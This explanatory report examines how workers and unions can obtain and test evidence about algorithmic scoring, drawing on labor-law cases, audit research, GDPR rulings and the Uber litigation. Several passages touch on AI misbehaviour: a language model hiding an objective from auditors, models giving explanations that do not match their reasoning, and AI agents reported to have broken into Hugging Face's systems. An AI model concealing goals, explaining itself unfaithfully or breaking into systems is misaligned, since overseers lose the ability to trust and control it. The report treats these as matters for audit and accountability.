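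In 1963 the union disputed several of these rates, and Fafnir gave it all the data behind them. Kermit Mead, a time-study expert from the union's parent organization, still couldn't check the rates. The company couldn't account for a 5% adjustment, and he couldn't judge the engineer's corrections for pace without watching the job. He asked to time the work himself, and the company refused.

In *Fafnir Bearing Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1966), the Second Circuit enforced the Board's order to let the union conduct its own study in the plant. Fafnir argued that it had already supplied everything in its files. The court replied that the company still had exclusive control of the missing information, and that without it the union would be playing "a game of blind man's bluff" when it chose which rates to take to arbitration. The court gave little weight to the company's main worry,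 that a study would distract employees, partly because an accurate study has to take place under normal conditions.

Tests can also spare an employer some disputes, because a union that finds a rate fair has little reason to keep fighting it. The union reported in its brief that its time-study department had examined more than 2,400 grievances between 1962 and 1965, dropped half as unjustified, and settled 99% of the rest without arbitration. Those are the union's own figures.

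The same court had refused a union this kind of access in *National Labor Relations Board v. Otis Elevator Co* (1953), although it ordered the company to hand over its time-study data. The court explained in *Fafnir* that nobody had yet examined Otis's data to see whether it was enough, and that it had thought the union could learn the rest by interviewing its members. A union should therefore ask for the existing data first, and be ready to say what the data doesn't show.

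The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) set out a general test in *Holyoke Water Power Co* (1985). A power plant in Massachusetts had a fan room so loud that people inside had to read lips. The union wanted its own industrial hygienist, a specialist in workplace hazards, to measure the noise. The company refused and supplied two sets of readings. One gave employees' average exposure but no specific measurement of the fan room. A technician had taken the other in the fan room, but he was not a hygienist and did not know whether conditions that day were typical.

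The Board had previously treated a request to enter a workplace like any other request for information. It now decided to weigh the employees' right to proper representation against the employer's right to control its property. The employer must allow as much access as the union needs to represent employees responsibly, but may refuse entry if some other method would work. The Board allowed the hygienist into the fan room for a reasonable period, but not into the rest of the plant, because nobody had shown a need for that.

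In *National Labor Relations Board v. Holyoke Water Power Company* (1985), the First Circuit enforced the Board's order. The readings could depend on where the meter stood and whether the doors were open, so the union could reasonably insist on its own expert. The visit would take a day at most. The court did not decide whether the Board's new test was right, because the union would have won under the old rule too.

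Hercules, a chemical company, made nitrocellulose by a secret process at its plant in Parlin, New Jersey, where an explosion in 1985 killed one worker and injured four. In *Hercules, Incorporated v. National Labor Relations Board* (1987), the Second Circuit required the company to admit the union's hygienist, on condition that the union sign a trade secret agreement. Employees and contractors in the nitrocellulose area already signed such agreements.

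An employer cannot always satisfy a union with a demonstration. After a 36-ton part crushed a crane operator at a Caterpillar factory, the company offered the union silent videos of a reenactment, filmed from one side. In *Caterpillar Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2015), the Seventh Circuit held that the videos were no substitute for an inspection, and that a union need not accept company data as conclusive on safety. Judge Manion agreed with the result but cautioned that the test was whether the union could do its job without entering the factory, not how serious the accident was.

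None of these rulings concerns software. *Fafnir* is probably the closest to the call center case, because it involved pay and a measurement that depended partly on someone's judgment. Submitting test recordings to a scoring system would also disrupt the insurer less than an outsider timing workers disrupts a factory. But the system belongs to the vendor, and the insurer can only give access to what it controls. The insurer could still submit the union's recordings if its account allows uploads.

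Under the *Holyoke* test, the insurer can also refuse to show the union the source code if a sample of logs would settle the question. The union therefore needs to know what each kind of access can and can't establish.

### Five kinds of access

| Access | What it can prove | What it can't prove | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the insurer and vendor decided and knew, such as the weightings or a poor test result | How the system behaves on real calls | Contract terms, plans, the vendor's methods |
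| Log sample | What happened to real agents, and which groups had more errors | Why it happened | Customers' and co-workers' personal details |
| Query access | Whether changing one thing, such as an accent, changes the verdict | What happened on past calls, or how the system treats inputs nobody tried | Behavior that people could learn to game or imitate |
| Supervised code review | Which inputs the program uses and how it adds up the points | What the language model has learned | The vendor's design |
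| Full access to weights | How the model responds, without relying on answers the vendor sends | That agents' calls go to the same model | The model itself, which a competitor could copy |

Auditors use different names for some of these kinds of access. *Black-box* access is query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing outputs. *Grey-box* access covers some of the model's internals, and *white-box* access covers all of them, including the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) added *outside-the-box* access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

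*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" a little differently, to mean the access a company typically has when it deploys someone else's model. The company has the logs and prompts, but not the weights or training data. The insurer is in this position, so without the vendor's help it can give the union at most the logs and prompts, which include much of what a suspended agent needs.

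Code review helps with some complaints more than others. A reviewer could find that the program around the language model attaches the agent's past scores to each transcript, or that it gives a zero whenever the recording cuts out. The union's test calls might never trigger the rule about recordings. But Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, thought that source code might add little to a general explanation of how a system works, outside a serious lawsuit or accident investigation. Code review would also miss a learned bias against an accent, because no line of the program would contain it.

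### How much access an audit needs

In 2024, Casper and his co-authors made a strong case against relying on queries alone. A system can receive so many inputs that no auditor can try them all, and the result depends on which ones the auditor picks. Queries also don't let an auditor examine a system's parts separately. Casper and his co-authors wanted serious audits to examine the model's internals and the developer's records as well. To protect the developer's secrets, they suggested letting auditors run analyses on its computers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at its offices.

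Outsiders have mostly not received this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often have only query access, and only if the developer agrees. A union local is unlikely to get more access than professional evaluators do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, 2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access, because it produces evidence about the particular system in use. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests that question by simulating audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power.

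In one experiment, researchers trained 1,650 small models that treated two groups unequally to varying degrees, and had an automated auditor estimate the gap for each. When the auditor had enough computing power, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the model's internals cut the error by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

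The results were very different when the auditor had to catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. It did better when it saw the raw score behind each answer, and better still when it saw the model's internal layers. These were tiny models with five inputs each, so the exact figures are weak evidence about call scoring. But the results suggest that the union can measure bias through queries if the answers are honest, and would struggle to detect false answers from the answers alone.

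Goyal and colleagues also mention a 2025 exercise in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only query access did not. An agent who suspects that her score is wrong has an easier task because she already knows what to look for.

Access on the holder's premises can come with strict limits. When AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. A union that accepts supervised access should settle such terms before its expert arrives.

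### Counting errors in a log sample

Suppose the system wrongly marks down 12% of calls by one group of agents and 24% of calls by a second group, who share an accent. The union doesn't know these rates, so it draws 50 random calls from each group. Reviewers who haven't seen the scores listen to the recordings and decide whether the agent deserved to lose points. In this sample, 6 calls from the first group and 12 from the second turn out to have been wrongly marked down.

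The gap in the sample is 12 percentage points, but another 100 calls would give a somewhat different gap. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the figure is. If the union drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The usual approximation is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates found in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of calls. With 50 calls from each group:

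0.12 ± 1.96 × √[ (0.12 × 0.88)/50 + (0.24 × 0.76)/50 ] = 0.12 ± 0.149

The interval runs from about −3 to 27 points. The system might be slightly harder on the first group or much harder on the second, so this sample can't show which group it treats more harshly. The insurer could truthfully report that it found "no statistically significant difference," and the agents might take that to mean there was no bias.

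With 200 calls from each group and the same error rates, the margin falls to 0.074 and the interval runs from about 5 to 19 percentage points, well above zero. Quadrupling the number of calls halves the width of the interval, because the margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of that number. If the true rates are 12% and 24%, a test with 50 calls per group has about a one-in-three chance of producing an interval above zero, while a test with 200 per group has almost a nine-in-ten chance.

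The union should therefore ask for the same number of calls from each group. A sample of 400 calls, half from each group, allows a much better comparison than a random sample of 500 in which one group accounts for only a tenth of the calls.

The number of agents the calls come from also matters. The formula is for independent calls, but one agent's calls tend to resemble each other. With a slight correlation of 0.05 between an agent's calls, 200 calls per group give an interval of roughly 2 to 22 points if they come from ten agents, and roughly 4 to 20 points if they come from 40 agents with five calls each.

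Even a clear gap doesn't show that accent is the cause. The second group might work nights, when callers are angrier, or use older headsets. The insurer would be right to raise these possibilities, and more logs might not rule them out.

### Changing only the accent

The union can test whether accent affects the scores by submitting pairs of recordings that are identical except for the accent. The union takes 200 short scripts from real calls, removes the customers' details, and has each one recorded in two accents. The system then scores all 400 recordings. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used the same principle when they changed an agent's name without changing the conversation.

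Only the pairs with different verdicts reveal anything about the accent. Suppose there are 30 of them. In 25, only the version with the second group's accent loses the point, and in the other 5, only the other version does. The estimated effect of the accent is (25 − 5)/200, or 10 percentage points. If b and c are the two kinds of changed pair and n is the number of scripts, the interval is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

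This gives about 5 to 15 points. Some of the 30 changes may be noise, but noise should change verdicts in each direction about equally often. If the accent made no difference, a split as lopsided as 25 to 5 would occur in about one in 3,000 tests.

The union should submit sound recordings rather than transcripts. A model that receives only transcripts can't respond to an accent directly, so the problem may arise earlier, when speech-recognition software mistranscribes accented speech. Comparing the two transcripts in each pair would show whether it does.

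Some newer models process sound directly, and accurate transcription doesn't guarantee that they answer all speakers equally well. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to put the same questions to three such models in six English accents. Two of the models transcribed every accent about equally well. But when an AI judge compared the answers in pairs, those given to speakers with Eastern European accents lost 192 comparisons and won 142.

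When the same judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, its ratings had shown no significant difference overall. A coarse scale can hide a real effect, so the union should record the confidence figures and total scores as well as the verdicts.

Their study cloned each accent from only two speakers, so something else about those voices, or a flaw in the cloning, might explain part of the result. The union can partly avoid this problem by using several speakers per accent, including some who record both versions themselves if they can do so convincingly. Repeating the test with new material also helps. *VIBE* (2026) did so with a second collection of recordings and found that the models ranked similarly for accent bias (a correlation of 0.76). Bias was much stronger when the models gave advice than when they reviewed job candidates, so a vendor can't rely on a good result from a different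 task.

Neither of the union's tests needs source code. The log sample compares the system's verdicts with human ones, and the paired test compares the system's verdicts with each other. The code might help the vendor fix the problem, but the union can show that the problem exists from recordings and verdicts. This weakens a request for the code under *Holyoke*. The union has a better case for query access, because logs alone can't separate the effect of the accent from the effect of the night shift.

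### How a test can mislead

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes three ways a company can make an unfair system pass an audit. It can choose a biased sample, answer the auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones, or give fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions. All three can also happen at a call center without anyone intending to deceive.

An insurer that picks the sample might leave out long calls because they take more time to redact. Suppose the system wrongly marks down 8% of the second group's short calls and 40% of their long ones, and half their calls are long. The true rate is 24%, but a sample without long calls would show 8%. The union can prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all calls in the period, with each call's length and agent code, and drawing the sample itself. It should check the list against work schedules for missing days.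 A sample of only disputed calls would overstate the error rate, because agents tend to dispute the scores that look wrong.

A test version can differ from the live one for harmless reasons. The vendor may have installed a newer model on it, or left out the personnel data that normally accompanies a transcript. But a company may also manipulate what testers see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner service than the public did.

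A company that knows the test questions can hide unfairness by changing very few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that if an auditor sends 400 queries, half from each group, the company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. In the union's sample of 400 calls, correcting 10 of the 48 wrongly marked calls in the second group would bring zero back inside the interval.

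Their remedy is to have the provider score a larger set of cases, say 2,000, while the auditor uses an encrypted lookup to collect 400 of the answers without revealing which ones. A provider that wants to pass must then falsify answers across the whole set, which makes the provider easier to catch. In their experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, though the chance stayed very low where one group made up only 8% of the cases.

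At the call center, the insurer could more simply mix the union's recordings into the ordinary calls under invented agent names, so that the vendor couldn't identify them, and delete their scores afterwards.

The union can also include calls whose live verdicts its members already have. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) finds that an auditor with independent knowledge of the likely answers is more likely to notice altered ones, as long as the company doesn't know what the auditor knows. If the union had live verdicts for 50 of 400 calls, and the vendor changed 10 answers without knowing which 50 the union could check, the union would have about a 74% chance of catching at least one change. A single mismatch could still be noise or an update, so the union should ask for the model version and run the call again before accusing the vendor.

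Explanations are the least reliable evidence of the three. Casper and colleagues report that when language models explain their decisions, the explanations tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. A coaching note such as "the agent did not acknowledge the customer's concern" may therefore be a plausible sentence that the model produced alongside the verdict, rather than the reason for it.

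Access to the model's internals doesn't yet solve this. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognize lies from the internal activity of four large language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on new kinds. An unfaithful coaching note isn't necessarily a lie, so such a detector might miss it.

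The union can check a note with a few queries. If the note says that the agent failed to acknowledge the customer's concern, the union can add a clear acknowledgment to the recording and submit it several times, in case the verdict varies. If the agent still loses the point every time, the note probably left out something that mattered. If she gets the point back, the note may be right, but the change could also have helped for another reason, such as making the recording longer. The union can test for that by adding a sentence of the same length about the weather instead.

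## Explanation: the rights of a single affected person

Most people scored by AI systems have no union that can ask for logs or run tests for them. A woman refused a loan may not know anyone else in her position. European law gives her a right she can use alone, by writing to the company that holds her data, without first having to show that anything went wrong.

### The right of access

The right comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in force since 2018. Anyone can ask an organization whether it processes personal data about them and get a copy of that data. The first copy is free, and the organization normally has a month to answer. The duty applies to the "controller," the organization that decides why and how to use the data.

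Article 15(1)(h) also requires the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved," and explain what the processing is likely to mean for the person. At a minimum, this applies to the decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can also demand that a human step in, give their point of view and contest the result.

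For years scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the GDPR mentions an explanation only in recital 71, one of the introductory passages that guide courts but do not create rights by themselves. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), many scholars doubted that such a right would achieve much, partly because the word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having a manager approve each result. The EU's earlier rule on automated decisions had hardly been used in practice.

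The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has since settled much of this in two cases about credit scores.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA about a woman the court calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets, and added that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

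In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score, because the credit agency, SCHUFA, would not have to give one and the bank generally would not have the details.

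An employer could be in the same position as the bank. Suppose the insurer also runs a call center in Hamburg, where it suspends nearly every agent whose average score falls below 70. The score would probably count as the decision even if a supervisor signs the letter, but probably not if supervisors regularly listen to the calls and overrule the software. OnLabor applies the same reasoning to promotions, where an employer that rubber-stamps an algorithm's ranking may be breaking the law.

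The agent's right to demand an explanation from the vendor is less certain. SCHUFA collects data for its own business and sells scores to many lenders, but a vendor that only processes recordings on the insurer's instructions is probably not a controller. In that case, the agent would have to ask the insurer, which would need the vendor's help to answer.

### The refused phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to conclude that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting." The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good.

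An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency supplied nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done its duty. CK went back to court, and the new court appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year.

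The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation so that they can contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision just because its system is complicated. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one used to refuse her the contract.

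The court suggested that a company might explain a score by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives an example from lending in which the applicant would have received the loan if she had asked for $16,000 less. An explanation like this is easy to understand and reveals little about the formula.

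An explanation that tells someone what to change can still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who sets out to make the change the bank described. She assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but with a complex model it may not. This kind of explanation also offers only recourse, a way to get a better result next time, which doesn't help a call center agent who disputes her score because the transcript garbled her words.

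She can instead request the transcript under the general right of access, because it is personal data about her. That right also covers scores that the employer or its software generated. The insurer may have to remove the customer's details first. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) favors a broad reading of the right to an explanation that would include any evidence that helps people understand how a decision was made. This makes sense for someone who wants to contest a decision, but the CJEU did not read the right that broadly.

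### Who reads the trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet claimed that a trade secret protected the rest of its method. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would disclose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Protecting a secret can limit the explanation, but it should not lead to a refusal to tell the person anything.

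Under US labor law, the employer must first propose an accommodation to the union. Under the European procedure, a neutral reader examines the documents, so the company can't simply assert that they are secret. This also protects the company, since the authority's staff must keep what they learn confidential. But somebody else may check the formula and the other customers' scores while CK sees only part of them or nothing, and a busy official may miss something that an expert on her side would notice.

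The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court, not the CJEU, must decide the dispute. More than five years after CK won a final ruling, Austrian judges still had to work out exactly what the agency had to tell her.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had gone to court to enforce the same rights in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Most of them worked in the UK. They belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union, and Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps gig workers get their data, supported them. In March 2021 a district court ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had recognized such a right before. The drivers lost on several other points and appealed.

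The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on April 4, 2023:

| Case | What the drivers sought | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, closed accounts | The reasons Uber had accused them of fraud and closed their accounts, and a finding that software had made the decision | Three of the four drivers won on both points |
| Uber, access to data | Their personal data, and information about how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings | An order to supply the data within a month or pay a penalty |
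| Ola, access to data | Their data, their "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles," and information about how Ola allocated rides | An order to supply the data |

Uber had answered one request with a general description in a PDF file. As WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains, the court did not accept a PDF as structured, machine-readable data. Without such data, nobody could have combined the drivers' records and analyzed them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the automated decisions the court recognized included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud, as well as dismissal.

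Uber argued that people had decided to close the accounts. Its software flagged possible fraud, and two employees on a risk team in Kraków investigated. Internal rules required them to consider facts other than the software's warning. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the employees' review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act," as Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports. That reversed the lower court's finding.

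Uber's main problem was a lack of evidence of real human involvement. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator adds that the court found no examples or figures of the team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him first, which made real human involvement plausible.

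An employer that wants a human review to count should therefore record what the reviewer looked at, whether the worker could respond, and how often reviewers disagree with the software. But the law has a weakness, because the fourth driver lost his claim to an explanation of the automated part once he was interviewed, although software had flagged him too. A worker can need to know why the software suspected him even if a manager then listened to his answer.

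Uber also claimed that an explanation would reveal how it detects fraud. The court rejected this for two reasons. The GDPR's exception for other people's rights applied only to copies of data, not to information about automated decisions, and Uber had not argued that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate. The CJEU's 2025 judgment has since undermined the first reason by allowing trade secrets to limit explanations as well. The second reason is still sound, and it resembles the Board's rule that an employer must prove its need for secrecy.

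The drivers did not get their explanation promptly even after they won. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied in two drivers' cases and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Regulators can punish poor explanations without waiting for a worker to sue. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined two food delivery companies, Foodinho and Deliveroo, about €2.5 million each. According to OnLabor, their systems scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results. The fines put pressure on the companies, but a particular rider can't learn from a fine why he got fewer orders.

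### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly closes the gap shown by the fourth Uber driver's case. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares this text with the GDPR's.

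Article 86 doesn't contain the word "solely", so an agent could use it even if a supervisor had listened to her calls and made a real choice, as long as the choice was based on the score. She would also know whom to ask, because the duty falls on the employer that made the decision.

The high-risk uses include recruitment, managing workers, and judging people's creditworthiness. The Act makes an exception for systems that don't significantly affect a human's decision, for instance because they only prepare it, but not for systems that profile people. Grading an agent's performance counts as profiling her, so the insurer probably couldn't use the exception. However, Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the person the same right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions and the Platform Work Directive will for many gig workers.

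Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but its starting date is now less certain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and lawmakers appear to have agreed in 2026 to delay those for uses such as employment and credit until December 2, 2027. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged but postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that the right to an explanation can't apply until those provisions do. An agent who wants an explanation in December 2026 would be wise to rely on the GDPR and mention Article 86 only as a second basis.

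### Notices of reasons in the United States

No general US law gives people a right to have an automated decision explained, but lenders have had to give reasons for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. In the notice, the lender must give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to know which agency supplied it, to get a free copy, and to dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

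OQ would have been better off under these rules in one respect. An American lender must give its reasons whether a person or a machine made the decision, so nobody has to argue about the meaning of "solely," and the lender can't send her to the scoring company instead. But the reasons can be very short, such as "too many recent applications for credit," and they don't show how much that factor counted or whether the system treats other applicants the same way. An employee suspended because of a call score has no comparable federal right to the reasons.

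Two states have gone further. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI would have applied to decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and other important services. If AI was a substantial factor in a decision against someone, the deployer would have had to give her the principal reasons, explain how the AI contributed, and identify the kinds of data used and where they came from. She could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human if feasible. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 to revise it. It then appears to have replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a Coloradan refused a job before then probably can't use either version.

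January 1, 2027, is also the deadline under California's privacy regulations for larger businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions about pay, promotion and suspension. They must notify people before using it and, on request, explain its purpose, its logic and the result for the person asking. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so California employers may soon be arguing, as Uber did, about what a human reviewer actually does. A business may also withhold trade secrets without first showing them to a regulator or court, a step the CJEU requires.

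| Rule | Decisions it covers | What one person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with significant effects, including scores that others follow closely | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system, with or without a human | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
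| US credit notices | Refusals of credit by a person or a machine | The principal reasons |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Decisions against someone in which AI was a substantial factor | The reasons, the AI's contribution, and the kinds and sources of data |
| California's privacy regulations | Significant decisions in which technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment | The purpose, the logic and the result |

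### Many requests together

All these rights give a person information about her own case, but even a truthful explanation of one case can fail to reveal a problem with the system. An agent may learn that she lost points for speaking unclearly, but not that the software marks down colleagues with her accent twice as often as others. The list of other people's scores that CK's expert wanted would have helped to reveal such a pattern, but the CJEU ruled that disputes over other people's data must go to the authority or court.

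Uber drivers have overcome some of these limits by combining the responses to their access requests. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed data that 258 UK drivers had obtained this way with the help of Worker Info Exchange, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver typically received 40 to 45 files, which the researchers had to clean and join before anyone could use them.

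The drivers wanted to know what had happened after Uber introduced "dynamic" pricing in London in 2023. Uber had previously kept a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Under the new system, the passenger's price and the driver's pay varied separately, and the app didn't show drivers what the passenger had paid. The combined data showed that Uber's median share rose in the following year and reached 50% on some trips. Most drivers earned less per hour, but a small number earned more and might have found nothing to complain about in their own data.

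The drivers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and comparing pay before and after the change can't rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for rides. Binns and colleagues caution that the files reflect Uber's categories. For example, Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a trip, so the team had to reconstruct the unpaid waiting time. The records are still better evidence than screenshots of the app because they came from Uber's internal systems.

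According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the companies argued in 2021 that requesting data for collective bargaining was an abuse of an individual right. The district court rejected the argument. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes moderators who used GDPR access requests to seek employment contracts and secrecy agreements they had not received when they were hired.

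Agents in Hamburg could do much the same without a union. If 40 of them each requested their own transcripts and verdicts, they could combine them into a log sample that the insurer had not selected. They would know one another's accents, so they wouldn't need the insurer to sort the calls by accent. They would still lack the calls of agents who didn't take part, and they couldn't get the vendor's tests and contract this way because those are not personal data about any of them.

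Workers who combine their complaints can persuade a regulator to examine what they can't see themselves. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for suspending drivers automatically. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the joint investigation. The authority found that Uber had permanently closed some low-rated drivers' accounts without any human involvement. Uber denies this and plans to appeal, according to Toby Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

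Worker Info Exchange's international foundation, WIE International, has used the same kind of data to seek compensation. In 2026 it brought a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, arguing that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation break Article 22. According to an extract from its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, economists used data from access requests to estimate that two-thirds of the UK drivers in the sample had lost income, averaging £5,337 a year. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports. The estimate is preliminary and comes from the drivers' side. The average covers only drivers who lost money, so it doesn't show how the new system affected drivers as a whole.

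## Representation: the rights of worker representatives in Europe

The analysis of Uber drivers' data appeared two years after the company changed how it set their pay. Workers who rely on access requests usually learn about a system only after it has affected them. Under European rules on worker representation, the employer must tell representatives about a system in advance, even if nobody has complained. A US employer may have to bargain before it changes working conditions, but the union mostly has to ask for the details.

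### What a platform must disclose

Since 2002, EU law has required larger employers to inform and consult employee representatives about major changes to how work is organized. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, adds detailed rules for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organize people's work through an app or website and manage them with automated systems. A directive binds governments, which must each write it into national law.

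The chapter on algorithmic management covers systems that monitor or evaluate people's work, and systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect them, such as who gets an order, how much it pays and whose account is closed. Because supporting a decision is enough for a system to be covered, a platform can't avoid the rules by having a manager approve what the software recommends.

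| Document | What it contains | When representatives get it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of monitoring systems | What the systems record, why and how, and who receives the data | Before first use, before changes that affect working conditions, and on request |
| Description of decision systems | The kinds of decision, the data and main parameters, the relative importance of those parameters, and the grounds for suspending people or refusing to pay them | At the same times |
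| Data protection impact assessment | The risks to people's data and how the platform will limit them | No fixed date |
| Evaluation of decisions | Effects on people, including working conditions and equal treatment | At least every two years |
| Workforce figures | The number of people working and, on request, their average hours and income | Updated at least every six months, or every year for small platforms if the government allows it |

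Individual workers get a concise version of the system descriptions by their first working day and can ask for the full version. Before recruitment starts, job applicants must be told about any system that will be used in it.

Suppose a delivery company with 400 employed couriers in Vilnius plans to rank them by a reliability score and give the highest-ranked first choice of shifts. Before it uses the score, it must tell the couriers' representatives in writing which data go into it and how much each main parameter matters. If missed shifts count heavily, the representatives can ask whether a shift missed because of flu counts the same as one missed without a reason. They can also check the data against the Directive's prohibitions, which include processing data on couriers' emotional state and trying to predict whether they will organize.

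The Directive leaves open whether "relative importance" means percentages or just a ranking. The representatives have a good argument for percentages, because the company must inform them "in a comprehensive and detailed form." But a model that learned its rules from past data may have no fixed percentages, so the company could only estimate them.

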